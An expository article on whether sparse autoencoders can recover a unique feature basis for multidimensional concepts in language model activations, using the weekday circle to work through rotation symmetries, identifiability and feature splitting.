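# Whether a unique feature basis can be identified inside multidimensional neural representations

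## Concepts that occupy more than one direction

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network through the quantities it computes on the way to its output. They often begin by writing the network's internal state on some input as a sum of simpler parts, hoping that each part stands for one concept. A common tool for finding these parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler model that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

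Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work best when a concept varies along a single direction. Some concepts fill a plane or a curved region instead, and the standard example is the days of the week. Many different sets of directions can then add up to the same internal states, so it is unclear whether the set an SAE returns reflects the network itself or how the SAE was trained. Statisticians would call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and stated assumptions together determine the answer.

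### Directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, and it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space, and the vector extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. A concept as the network represents it is called a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is the value of one feature and each W is that feature's direction.

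Researchers have to look for these directions because the vector's raw coordinates are often poor candidates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one multiplied every word embedding by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse, the model would behave identically but have different coordinates. They say the same applies to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

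A representation may have far more features than coordinates. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of these extra directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed it in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, a network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, a network represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the features in neighbouring directions.

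Features can share dimensions with little loss if they are rarely active and the readout is nonlinear. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest case, two features sharing one dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer. It is less certain how far the toy results carry over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this.

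### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of many directions, a model trained to write them as sparse sums might find those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of this idea to language models. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, has an encoder and a decoder:

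z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector, W and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit with an activation value and one decoder direction (a column of D). The direction alone is also called an atom. The columns of D form the dictionary, and z is the code for a given input. The dictionary usually has many more columns than x has coordinates; the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents.

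Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term measures reconstruction error. The right term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation values weighted by λ, and it favours codes in which most latents are zero. The penalty also causes shrinkage. Suppose a single latent with a decoder direction of length one should take the value a. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 instead of at z = a (or at z = 0 if a ≤ λ/2).

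A TopK SAE is trained on reconstruction error alone, without the sparsity penalty that pulls values towards zero. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active latents directly. But the same k then applies to every input, regardless of how many concepts the input contains. Latents can also go dead because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes, they stop receiving a training signal when they are no longer selected.

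Neither version guarantees that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by packing its directions densely through the space, though such a dictionary would contain no structure.

### When a concept needs a plane

An SAE gives each latent one direction, which suits concepts that occupy only one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a concept is irreducibly multidimensional. Many things occupy two dimensions without being irreducibly two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two separate one-dimensional features that happen to appear together.

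Their definition treats a feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The distribution is separable, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowing a is no help in predicting b.
- The distribution is a mixture of two non-overlapping parts, one of which has lower dimension. On some fraction of the inputs b sits at zero and only a varies.

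Engels and colleagues suggest that latitude and longitude may be a separable feature and that dog breed, with one direction for each breed, may be a mixture. From here on, "multidimensional feature" means a feature with two or more dimensions that no rotation and shift can reduce.

The running example is the weekday circle, where the days are numbered α = 0 to 6 and each sits at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). A full circle passes both tests. Its coordinates depend on each other, since a horizontal position of 1 forces the vertical position to be 0, and they remain dependent under any rotation because a rotated circle is the same circle. It is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability when the values are spread continuously around the circumference. With only the seven exact points, however, a line through two of them contains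 two sevenths of the probability, so on a strict reading the feature is a mixture.

Because real activations scatter, Engels and colleagues in practice replaced the yes-or-no criterion with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that can fall within a thin band around zero when projected onto a line. They grouped SAE decoder directions in GPT-2 by similarity and scored the resulting 1,000 clusters. Weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They acknowledge that the scores are matters of degree, and most of the high-ranking clusters had no obvious interpretation.

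There is better evidence that some models use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They located the plane containing the circle, moved the activation's position in that plane to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer followed the angle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as naming weekdays at random would, so a model can have the circle without using it for this task.

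Calling the representation of the days of the week a circle simplifies it somewhat. In ordinary text, the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But in Mistral 7B, phrases like "very late on Monday" fall part of the way towards Tuesday, which suggests that the positions between days are meaningful. The SAE clusters also have an intensity direction along which the radius changes, so the whole object looks more like a cone.

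### The dimension of a curve and the dimension of its subspace

The dimension of the weekday circle can be counted in two ways. The circle is one-dimensional as a curve, because a single coordinate, the angle, specifies each point on it. But the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane, which has two dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write d for the intrinsic dimension and k for the dimension of the containing subspace, so the circle has d = 1 and k = 2. A cone's surface has d = 2 and k = 3. So does a paraboloid, the shape they report for colours in Llama 3.1 8B, with hue varying around it.

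The distinction matters for SAEs because a decoder only adds up directions. To reconstruct every point of the circle with the same small set of latents, it needs enough directions to span the plane. No single latent represents the angle. The plane also does not determine which axes to use within it.

### Pieces of differing dimension

Different concepts may have different dimensions, and a network's representations need not form a manifold, a smooth surface of constant dimension. They could instead form a stratified space, which consists of several manifolds, each with its own dimension. For example, the floor of a room with a corridor leading off it is two-dimensional in the room and close to one-dimensional in the corridor.

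Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that language models assign to tokens, before any layer processes them, lie on a single smooth surface, or manifold. Near a point on an n-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within distance r grows roughly as r to the power n, so a plot of log count against log distance has a slope of about n. A sudden change of slope within a small enough radius is evidence against a manifold. They found significant changes at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B.

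These shares are tiny, around one token in a thousand. A few bad points are enough to reject a manifold in the strict sense, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the space. The spread of the slopes is more directly relevant to strata. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius estimates ranges from 9 to 220. However, the absolute values of such estimates are unreliable. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that standard estimators are too high in some regions and too low in others even on the room-and-corridor shape, where the right answer is known. Robinson and colleagues add that strong curvature could also cause their rejections, and that rejecting a smooth surface does not show what structure is there instead.

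For activations deeper in the network, *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) trained a mixture of experts on last-layer embeddings of reviews, tweets and news. The mixture consists of several small dictionary models and a gate that assigns inputs among them. The resulting strata had dimensions from 2 to 16 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 5 to 15 for RoBERTa. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five beforehand, so the method could not have returned a single piece. They also measured dimension by counting the perpendicular directions needed to cover 75% of the variance. That measure is closer to k than to d, so a single curve that bends through many directions would be assigned a high dimension.

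Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) also claim stratification in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, but they infer it from how the rank of a matrix built from SAE codes changes under noise, which is evidence about the codes more than the activations. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that in early and middle layers, a token's nearest neighbours are almost all the same word in other contexts, so local dimension there may mostly reflect how one word varies. Together, the studies make a single manifold of constant dimension look doubtful, but they do not reliably identify the separate pieces.

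### The additive mixture of manifolds

To reason about what an SAE could recover, one needs a definite picture of what is there. Bhalla and colleagues propose the additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points, one from each concept that is active on the input:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ), summing over a small set S of active concepts

Each mᵢ is a position on concept i's manifold, such as an angle on the weekday circle, and fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the subspace dimensions kᵢ add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. The formula also produces strata without further assumptions. Inputs that activate only the weekday circle lie on a one-dimensional stratum, while inputs that also activate a two-dimensional colour surface generally lie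 on a three-dimensional one.

This is a modelling assumption, and Bhalla and colleagues state that they do not claim real networks satisfy it. They describe even the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. The assumption is useful because it gives the question "did the SAE recover the concept?" a definite meaning.

### Identifiable and interpretable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability by comparing two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. Call their encoders f and f′ and their dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if there is a matrix Π that only reorders latents and flips their signs, such that

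‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every input x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

with small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂. Codes and dictionaries both have to match. Reordering is harmless because the numbering of latents carries no information, and a sign flip is harmless in SAEs that allow negative activations.

Nelson and colleagues call this statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which means recovering the concepts that generated the data. Nobody can check structural identifiability directly without knowing those concepts. It requires agreement between runs, since two runs that return different dictionaries cannot both be right. But agreement isn't sufficient, because the training method can bias both runs toward the same answer.

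Interpretability is a separate property. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are useful for, calls a feature interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept that people can describe in words. One SAE might have a latent pointing at Monday on the weekday circle, while another has latents in that plane that are all slightly rotated, so that one points midway between Saturday and Sunday. A person looking at the inputs that activate these two latents could reasonably label the first "Monday" and the second "weekend", but neither label would show that the data favour one set of directions over the other. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Conversely, the data might uniquely determine a latent that nobody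 has a description for.

Three recurring observations have led researchers to doubt that SAE latents are identifiable. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several latents, often more as the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific latent represents the concept there. Seed dependence means that SAEs that differ only in their random initialisation learn different latents.

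## What perfect reconstruction leaves undetermined

A linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU or sparsity penalty, is the simplest model in which many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace and the autoencoder has k latents. The columns of its decoder D are orthonormal, so DᵀD = I, and its encoder is Dᵀ. The code for an input x is z = Dᵀx, and the reconstruction is DDᵀx.

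Now replace D with DQ, where Q is any rotation of the k coordinates. Rotating and then rotating back does nothing, so QQᵀ = I and

(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

Rotating the axes by Q changes each input's code from z to Qᵀz but leaves its reconstruction exactly the same. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 45-degree turn in a plane. On the weekday circle, with Monday at angle zero, the original axes point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the turned axes point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

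| Day | Code on the original axes | Code on the turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.99, 0.11) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (0.53, 0.85) |

In terms of the turned axes, Monday is 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71), which is (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0). The other days work the same way. One of the original latents points straight at Monday, while one of the turned latents points almost at Tuesday.

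Rotating the latents does not affect a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the codes) that reads all of them, because its weights can rotate with the axes. A probe that reads only one latent may get worse. Gupte and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and fine-tuned an SAE to keep up. Probes recovered if they read the whole code, but not if they read only the top few latents. The researchers caution that rotation could explain this but that they have not shown it does, and their results for Gemma-2-2B varied between layers.

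### Any invertible change of basis

The axes don't have to be perpendicular. With (1, 0) and (1, 1) as decoder directions, the point (3, 1) has the code (2, 1), and the reconstruction is still perfect. In general, replacing the encoder E with GE and the decoder D with DG⁻¹ leaves the product DE unchanged for any invertible matrix G. In a plane, G has four free numbers, whereas a rotation has only one, its angle.

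*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that training a linear autoencoder finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but doesn't favor any basis within it. With fewer latents than the data have dimensions, the autoencoder cannot reconstruct the data perfectly, and the best it can do is project them onto this subspace. The subspace is unique only if there is a gap between the smallest variance it includes and the largest it leaves out.

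Penalties on the weights can reduce the freedom. Kunin and colleagues added the squared size of the encoder and decoder to the loss, which leaves only rotations and reflections. The 2020 paper *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* gives each latent a different penalty weight, which leaves only reflections. But the latents can only line up with the directions of greatest variance if the variance differs between directions. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so this penalty cannot determine axes for the weekdays.

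*Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) notes that a ReLU also prevents latents from being mixed freely. Each latent can only be rescaled by a positive factor, making its decoder direction longer and its activations smaller. SAEs commonly fix decoder directions at length one, because otherwise making every direction ten times longer would cut the L1 penalty tenfold without changing the reconstruction.

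However, this restriction applies to a fixed number of latents. Two ReLU latents that point in opposite directions can represent a coordinate of either sign, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Four latents can therefore reproduce any pair of axes in the plane. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that often found such opposing pairs in trained dictionaries.

### More directions than dimensions

When a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, the code can be ambiguous even if the dictionary is known. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same point. An L1 penalty resolves this case by favoring the first code, because the codes have L1 norms of 1 and 4.

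A limit on the number of active latents may not resolve the ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with two pairs of directions in the same plane. In one version, the first pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair and also 0.745 times the sum of the second. Both codes use two latents, so the objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 does not distinguish between them, although an L1 penalty would be lower for the second pair (1.49 against 2).

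Their theorem shows that, with such a dictionary, for any encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well under the same limit on active latents but activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but assign different codes to the same input. This is an existence result, and its proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The proof also allows negative codes, which a ReLU rules out. But the construction is less artificial for a multidimensional feature, where several atoms may well lie in one plane.

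### Why a sparsity penalty leaves the angle open

Sparsity does distinguish between codes for a single input. Monday has an L1 penalty of 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the turned axes. This difference doesn't settle the angle, because training minimises the average penalty over all inputs, and a turn that raises the penalty for Monday can lower it for Tuesday.

The following argument shows when these changes cancel exactly. Take any SAE with encoder f and decoder D, and place the origin at the centre of the circle. Let R be a rotation of the activation space that turns the plane of the circle and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. Now turn the whole SAE:

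f′(x) = f(Rᵀx) and D′ = RD

The new encoder applies the inverse of R to the input before encoding it, and the new decoder directions are the old ones rotated by R. This is still an ordinary SAE, because the encoder's weight matrix can absorb the inverse rotation. R rotates all the latents' directions together, preserving the angles between them, and unlike Q above, it does not mix the latents.

1. The turned SAE gives the input Rx the code f(RᵀRx) = f(x), which is the code that the original SAE gives x.
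2. Its reconstruction of Rx is RDf(x), the original reconstruction of x after the same turn. Rotations preserve distances, so the reconstruction error is the same.
3. The sparsity penalty depends only on the code, so it is also the same.

The turned SAE therefore has the same loss on Rx as the original SAE has on x. If Rx is as likely as x for every x, the two SAEs have the same average loss. This holds for L1, TopK and any other penalty computed from the codes alone. It also holds for the unequal weight penalties described above, since turning a direction does not change its length. A sparsity penalty can therefore determine how the latents are arranged relative to each other, but not the angle of the whole arrangement.

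Suppose the data are spread evenly around the circle and the best dictionary has n evenly spaced directions. Rotating the dictionary by 360/n degrees only renumbers the latents, but any smaller rotation gives a different dictionary with the same loss. With seven directions, the latents of two runs can be up to 26 degrees apart even after the best matching. With 100 directions, they can be at most 1.8 degrees apart, so comparing decoder directions would hardly reveal the difference.

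The symmetry argument requires the whole activation to look the same after the rotation, but an activation usually contains other concepts too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives conditions under which these can be ignored: each latent responds to only one feature, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The loss then splits into a separate term for each feature, and the argument applies to one plane at a time. In superposition the subspaces cannot all be perpendicular, so interference from neighbouring features might make the loss slightly lower at some angles than at others.

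### How clumped data break the symmetry

An evenly filled circle and a round Gaussian cloud look the same after any rotation. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle look the same only after rotations by a multiple of one seventh of a full turn, so any other rotation may change the loss.

The size of the difference depends on the dictionary. The table gives the average L1 norm of the codes that perfectly reconstruct points on a circle of radius one. Codes can be negative for the two perpendicular axes (a ReLU SAE would need four latents, with the same L1 norm) but not for the seven evenly spaced directions.

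| Dictionary | Even circle, any angle | Seven weekdays, best angle | Seven weekdays, worst angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular axes | 1.273 | 1.268 | 1.276 |
| Seven directions | 1.073 | 1.000 | 1.110 |

With seven directions, the best angle aligns one latent with each day, so each day activates only that latent. At the worst angle, every day falls halfway between two latents and activates each at 0.555. This doubles the number of active latents and raises their total activation by 11%. Clumped data therefore give this dictionary a clear preferred angle, and the rotations that remain undetermined only renumber its latents.

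For two axes the gap is only 0.6%, which could easily be lost in the noise of training. There are also seven equally good angles, each with one axis running through a different day. If some days were more common in the data than others, that could break the remaining tie. (Why an SAE would use seven latents for a plane at all depends on what sparsity rewards, which is the subject of the next section.)

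Bhalla and colleagues examined how SAEs divide the space around the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points throughout that space and recorded which latent responded most strongly to each. The latents tended to be selective for single days, as one would expect if the clusters set the angle. But the boundaries between the latents' regions differed between types of SAE, so the clusters do not fully determine how the space is divided.

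A preferred angle of this kind also depends on the SAE's training inputs. If the training text contained many more phrases like "very late on Monday", which fall between two days, the clusters would blur into an even circle and the preference would weaken, even though the network had not changed.

### Relabelling positions on a curved region

Each weekday can also be described by its position along the circle instead of by coordinates on axes in the plane. The position is less ambiguous than the axes, but the numbers that label it are still a matter of choice. The angle θ works, and so does θ′ = θ + 0.5 sin θ, which also increases smoothly and goes once around the circle. A decoder that takes θ′ as input can convert it back to θ and reproduce exactly the same points.

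Neighbouring days are 0.90 radians apart in θ. In θ′, Monday and Tuesday are 1.29 radians apart, while Thursday and Friday are only 0.46 apart. Reconstruction gives no reason to prefer either set of gaps. In general, all smooth relabellings with smooth inverses are possible, and they form a much larger family than the rotations.

*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) examines which quantities stay the same under such relabelling. It compares two smooth decoders that trace out the same surface, assuming that neither sends two different positions to the same point or flattens any direction. The relabelling that connects them is then smooth in both directions, and the length of a decoded path along the surface is the same for both models. For example, the arc from Monday to Tuesday has length 0.90 in either coordinate. Angles,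 areas, volumes and shortest distances along the surface also stay the same. Straight-line distances between the labels generally change, unless the decoder has no curvature.

This guarantee depends on how we choose to measure distance in the data space, which here is the activation space. Retraining the autoencoder does not change that space, so Euclidean distance is a reasonable choice. But the change of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues described would alter Euclidean distances without changing the network's behaviour. Lengths on the weekday circle are therefore well defined for a given set of activations, but the network's behaviour does not fix them.

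Two or more coordinates, such as the hue and lightness of a colour, must also be separated from each other. The impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) shows that if the decoder can be any function, infinitely many models with different independent coordinates produce exactly the same data. This is true even for distributions that are not symmetric under rotation, such as a uniform distribution over a square. One can convert each coordinate of the square to the Gaussian value of the same rank, rotate the resulting pair, and convert back. The new coordinates are again independent and fill the square evenly, but each depends on both old ones.

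An SAE cannot warp coordinates like this with a fixed pair of latents, because its decoder is linear. It can instead tile the curve with many latents, each active on a small part of it. Perfect reconstruction then leaves open where each tile begins and ends.

### What every perfect solution shares

Some things are the same whichever solution a training run arrives at. If the data from one concept fill a subspace and the reconstruction is perfect, then the following are determined:

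- the subspace itself, since the decoder directions in use must at least span it;
- the perpendicular projection onto that subspace, which does not depend on the axes used to compute it;
- the reconstruction of every input, along with anything computed from it;
- for a curved region, the set of points it occupies and the lengths and angles measured along it, once a distance in activation space has been chosen.

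Reconstruction alone does not determine the direction of any single latent, its activation values, how many latents are active on an input, or the label attached to a position on a curve.

Bhalla and colleagues found this division in practice when they compared different SAEs trained on the same layer. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but the codes for points on a particular manifold matched strongly, which suggests that the SAEs preserved the same geometry using different latents. They propose that "multiple equivalent bases or tilings" explain why dictionaries are unstable. However, they compared different types of SAE, so their results don't separate the effect of a free choice of basis from the effect of different training objectives.

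A researcher also learns little from the surviving subspace, because a dictionary with thousands of atoms normally spans the entire activation space. When it does, its span does not distinguish the weekday plane from any other. To recover that plane, the researcher first has to isolate either the inputs that vary only in the day or the latents that represent the day.

### Three causes of an unwanted dictionary

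An SAE may return directions that a researcher did not want because several bases satisfy the objective equally well, because the objective's single best solution is the wrong one, or because training failed to reach the best solution. These explanations imply different results when one trains several SAEs that differ only in their random initialisation.

| Cause | Do the runs agree? | Loss across runs | Effect of more data |
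|---|---|---|---|
| Several solutions tie for the lowest loss | No | Equal | None |
| The objective's best solution is not the wanted one | Yes | Equal | Runs agree more closely |
| Training stops early or gets stuck | No | Unequal | No reliable effect |

The relevant loss includes the sparsity penalty and should be measured on data not used in training. Reconstruction error alone would be misleading, because two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well while incurring different sparsity penalties.

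More data cannot break a tie because the tied solutions fit the full distribution equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise stresses that even infinite data cannot distinguish between sets of independent coordinates without further assumptions. A finite sample can hide a tie, though. A thousand points drawn from an even circle are never perfectly even, so some angle fits them slightly better than the rest. Runs on the same sample might agree on that angle, but a different angle would fit a fresh sample best.

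Training runs can also agree on a property that the loss leaves completely undetermined, so their agreement can hide other, equally good solutions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied linear autoencoders with fewer latents than data dimensions, where one can enlarge the decoder and shrink the encoder without changing the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, steadily enlarged the decoder until the training steps were close to unstable. This result is about scale rather than angle.

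Agreement between training runs does not show that the learned features are correct if the objective itself is flawed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, with an L1 penalty, turning a surplus decoder direction within a feature's subspace never raises the loss and lowers it on some inputs. The objective therefore rewards using more directions than the subspace needs, and better training would only make the SAE do so more consistently. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different mismatch, in which SAEs fully recover the true features only when these are extremely sparse, and otherwise shrink or lose some of them.

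The evidence for failed training is more indirect. Nelson and colleagues replaced the usual one-step encoder with a more expressive one that refines its code over several steps. On synthetic data, this made the runs almost identical. On Pythia-160M, it reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the latents that different runs activated fell from 0.53 to 0.38 (1 would be complete agreement). They conclude that the main remaining obstacle is probably optimisation. That is plausible, but they give only one error figure for each design, and we would need the loss of each run to distinguish failed training from different solutions with equal loss.

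Equal losses across training runs do not prove that the angle is free, because training could get stuck in different solutions that happen to be about equally good. A more direct check for a continuous symmetry is to rotate one trained SAE's encoder and decoder together inside the plane and recompute the loss at each angle. If the loss stays flat, the angle is free. If it rises, something in the data or the objective favours the angle that training found.

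More than one cause can operate at once. If data points are spread evenly around a circle, the objective may favour a ring of many narrow latents over the two axes the researcher wanted, without fixing the ring's rotation. Different runs would then produce the same number and spacing of latents, but with different directions.

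## Why sparse autoencoders split a multidimensional concept

A ReLU SAE needs only four latents to reconstruct a circle, two for each axis of the plane. Trained SAEs often use more, with each latent active on a smaller part of the concept. The sparsity constraint explains much of this feature splitting, because narrower latents let the SAE reconstruct a point with fewer or smaller activations.

### Covering a circle with more latents

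In one example, an SAE with N latents encodes points spread evenly around a unit circle centred on the origin. Its decoder directions have unit length and are evenly spaced around the circle, and its activations cannot be negative. Neighbouring directions are 2a apart, where a = π/N radians, so every point is within an angle a of its nearest direction.

Suppose first that only one latent may be active on each input. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best activation is cos φ, and the part that this latent misses has length sin φ. All values of φ from −a to a are equally likely, so the mean squared error is

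average of sin²φ = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

Now let the directions on either side of the point both be active, which allows exact reconstruction. Measure the point's angle ψ from the line halfway between them. Each direction extends cos a along this line and the point extends cos ψ, so the activations must satisfy (z₁ + z₂) cos a = cos ψ. Their sum, which is the L1 norm, is therefore cos ψ / cos a. The average of cos ψ from −a to a is sin(a)/a, so the mean L1 norm is

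sin(a) / (a cos a) = tan(a)/a

| Number of latents N | Mean squared error, one active latent | Mean L1 norm, exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Both quantities fall with every added latent. For large N, the error is close to a²/3 and the L1 norm is close to 1 + a²/3, so doubling the number of latents cuts both the error and the norm's excess over 1 to about a quarter. The norm cannot go below 1, because unit vectors weighted by activations that total less than 1 cannot sum to a point at distance 1 from the origin.

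Rotating the whole set of directions changes neither column, by the symmetry argument in the previous section. Sparsity therefore favours splitting the circle but does not determine where the pieces lie.

The table assumes the best possible codes, which a one-step encoder can produce exactly only for N = 4, where each activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the latent's direction, with negative values set to zero. With more latents, the ideal activation has a sharp peak at the latent's direction, while a ReLU latent's activation varies smoothly wherever it is positive. A trained SAE should therefore gain somewhat less than the table suggests. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this same circle. The SAEs' total loss fell slightly as more latents tiled the circle, and levelled off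 only after dozens of latents.

### Too few active latents for the dimensions

The one-latent column is a case of a more general result. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a lower bound on the number of directions an SAE needs when fewer latents may be active than the feature has dimensions. Let m be the dimension of the feature's subspace, s the number of latents that may be active for it at once, t the distance of its points from the origin, and ε the largest error allowed. If s is smaller than m, then

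N ≥ C (t/ε)^((m − s)/s)

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on ε.

The proof compares areas. Any s directions span a flat space of at most s dimensions. The points of the sphere within ε of this space form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(m − s). There are at most sN^s ways to choose up to s latents from N, and the bands for all these choices must together cover the feature. So N^s must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(m − s), and taking the s-th root gives the bound.

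For the circle with one active latent, halving the allowed error doubles the bound on the number of latents. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active latent, by 2 with three, and by 1.15 with five. Once the number of active latents s reaches the feature's dimension m, a basis of m directions reconstructs the feature exactly (a ReLU SAE may need twice as many), so nothing forces the SAE to split the feature.

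The bound assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere, meaning that every direction within some angle ρ of a central one occurs at distance t. It also requires ε to be below t sin ρ. An evenly filled circle meets the first condition, but seven exact weekday points do not. Seven latents can reconstruct those points perfectly with one active at a time. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions also fails the first condition, because it has no area on the sphere. The number of single latents needed to follow such a curve grows with its length divided by ε, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

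The paper extends the bound to inputs with several features and some noise by adding the interference to ε. But the extension assumes that fewer than m latents are active across the whole input, whereas the paper's GPT-2 comparisons use between 30 and 240. In practice, a shortage of active latents is more likely to arise because many concepts share them.

In the same paper, the researchers tested this case with synthetic activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256 with between 1 and 16 dimensions. The TopK SAEs had 4,096 latents, with either 64 or 32 active at a time. For every feature, the researchers counted the latents that accounted for 90% of the SAE's output within that feature's subspace.

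| Active latents | Latents per 1-dimensional feature | Per 4-dimensional feature | Per 16-dimensional feature | Variance explained, 16-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 31.8 | 92.6% |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 646.8 | 47.1% |

With the larger budget, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as it would if it represented each axis with an opposing pair. If the feature dimensions were spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features would need about 34 active latents on average, so a budget of 32 is slightly too small. At that budget, the SAE split the largest features but left the small ones intact. The figure of 646.8 probably overstates the splitting, because when an SAE reconstructs a feature this badly, more of its output in that feature's subspace comes from latents for other features that overlap with the subspace.

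### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

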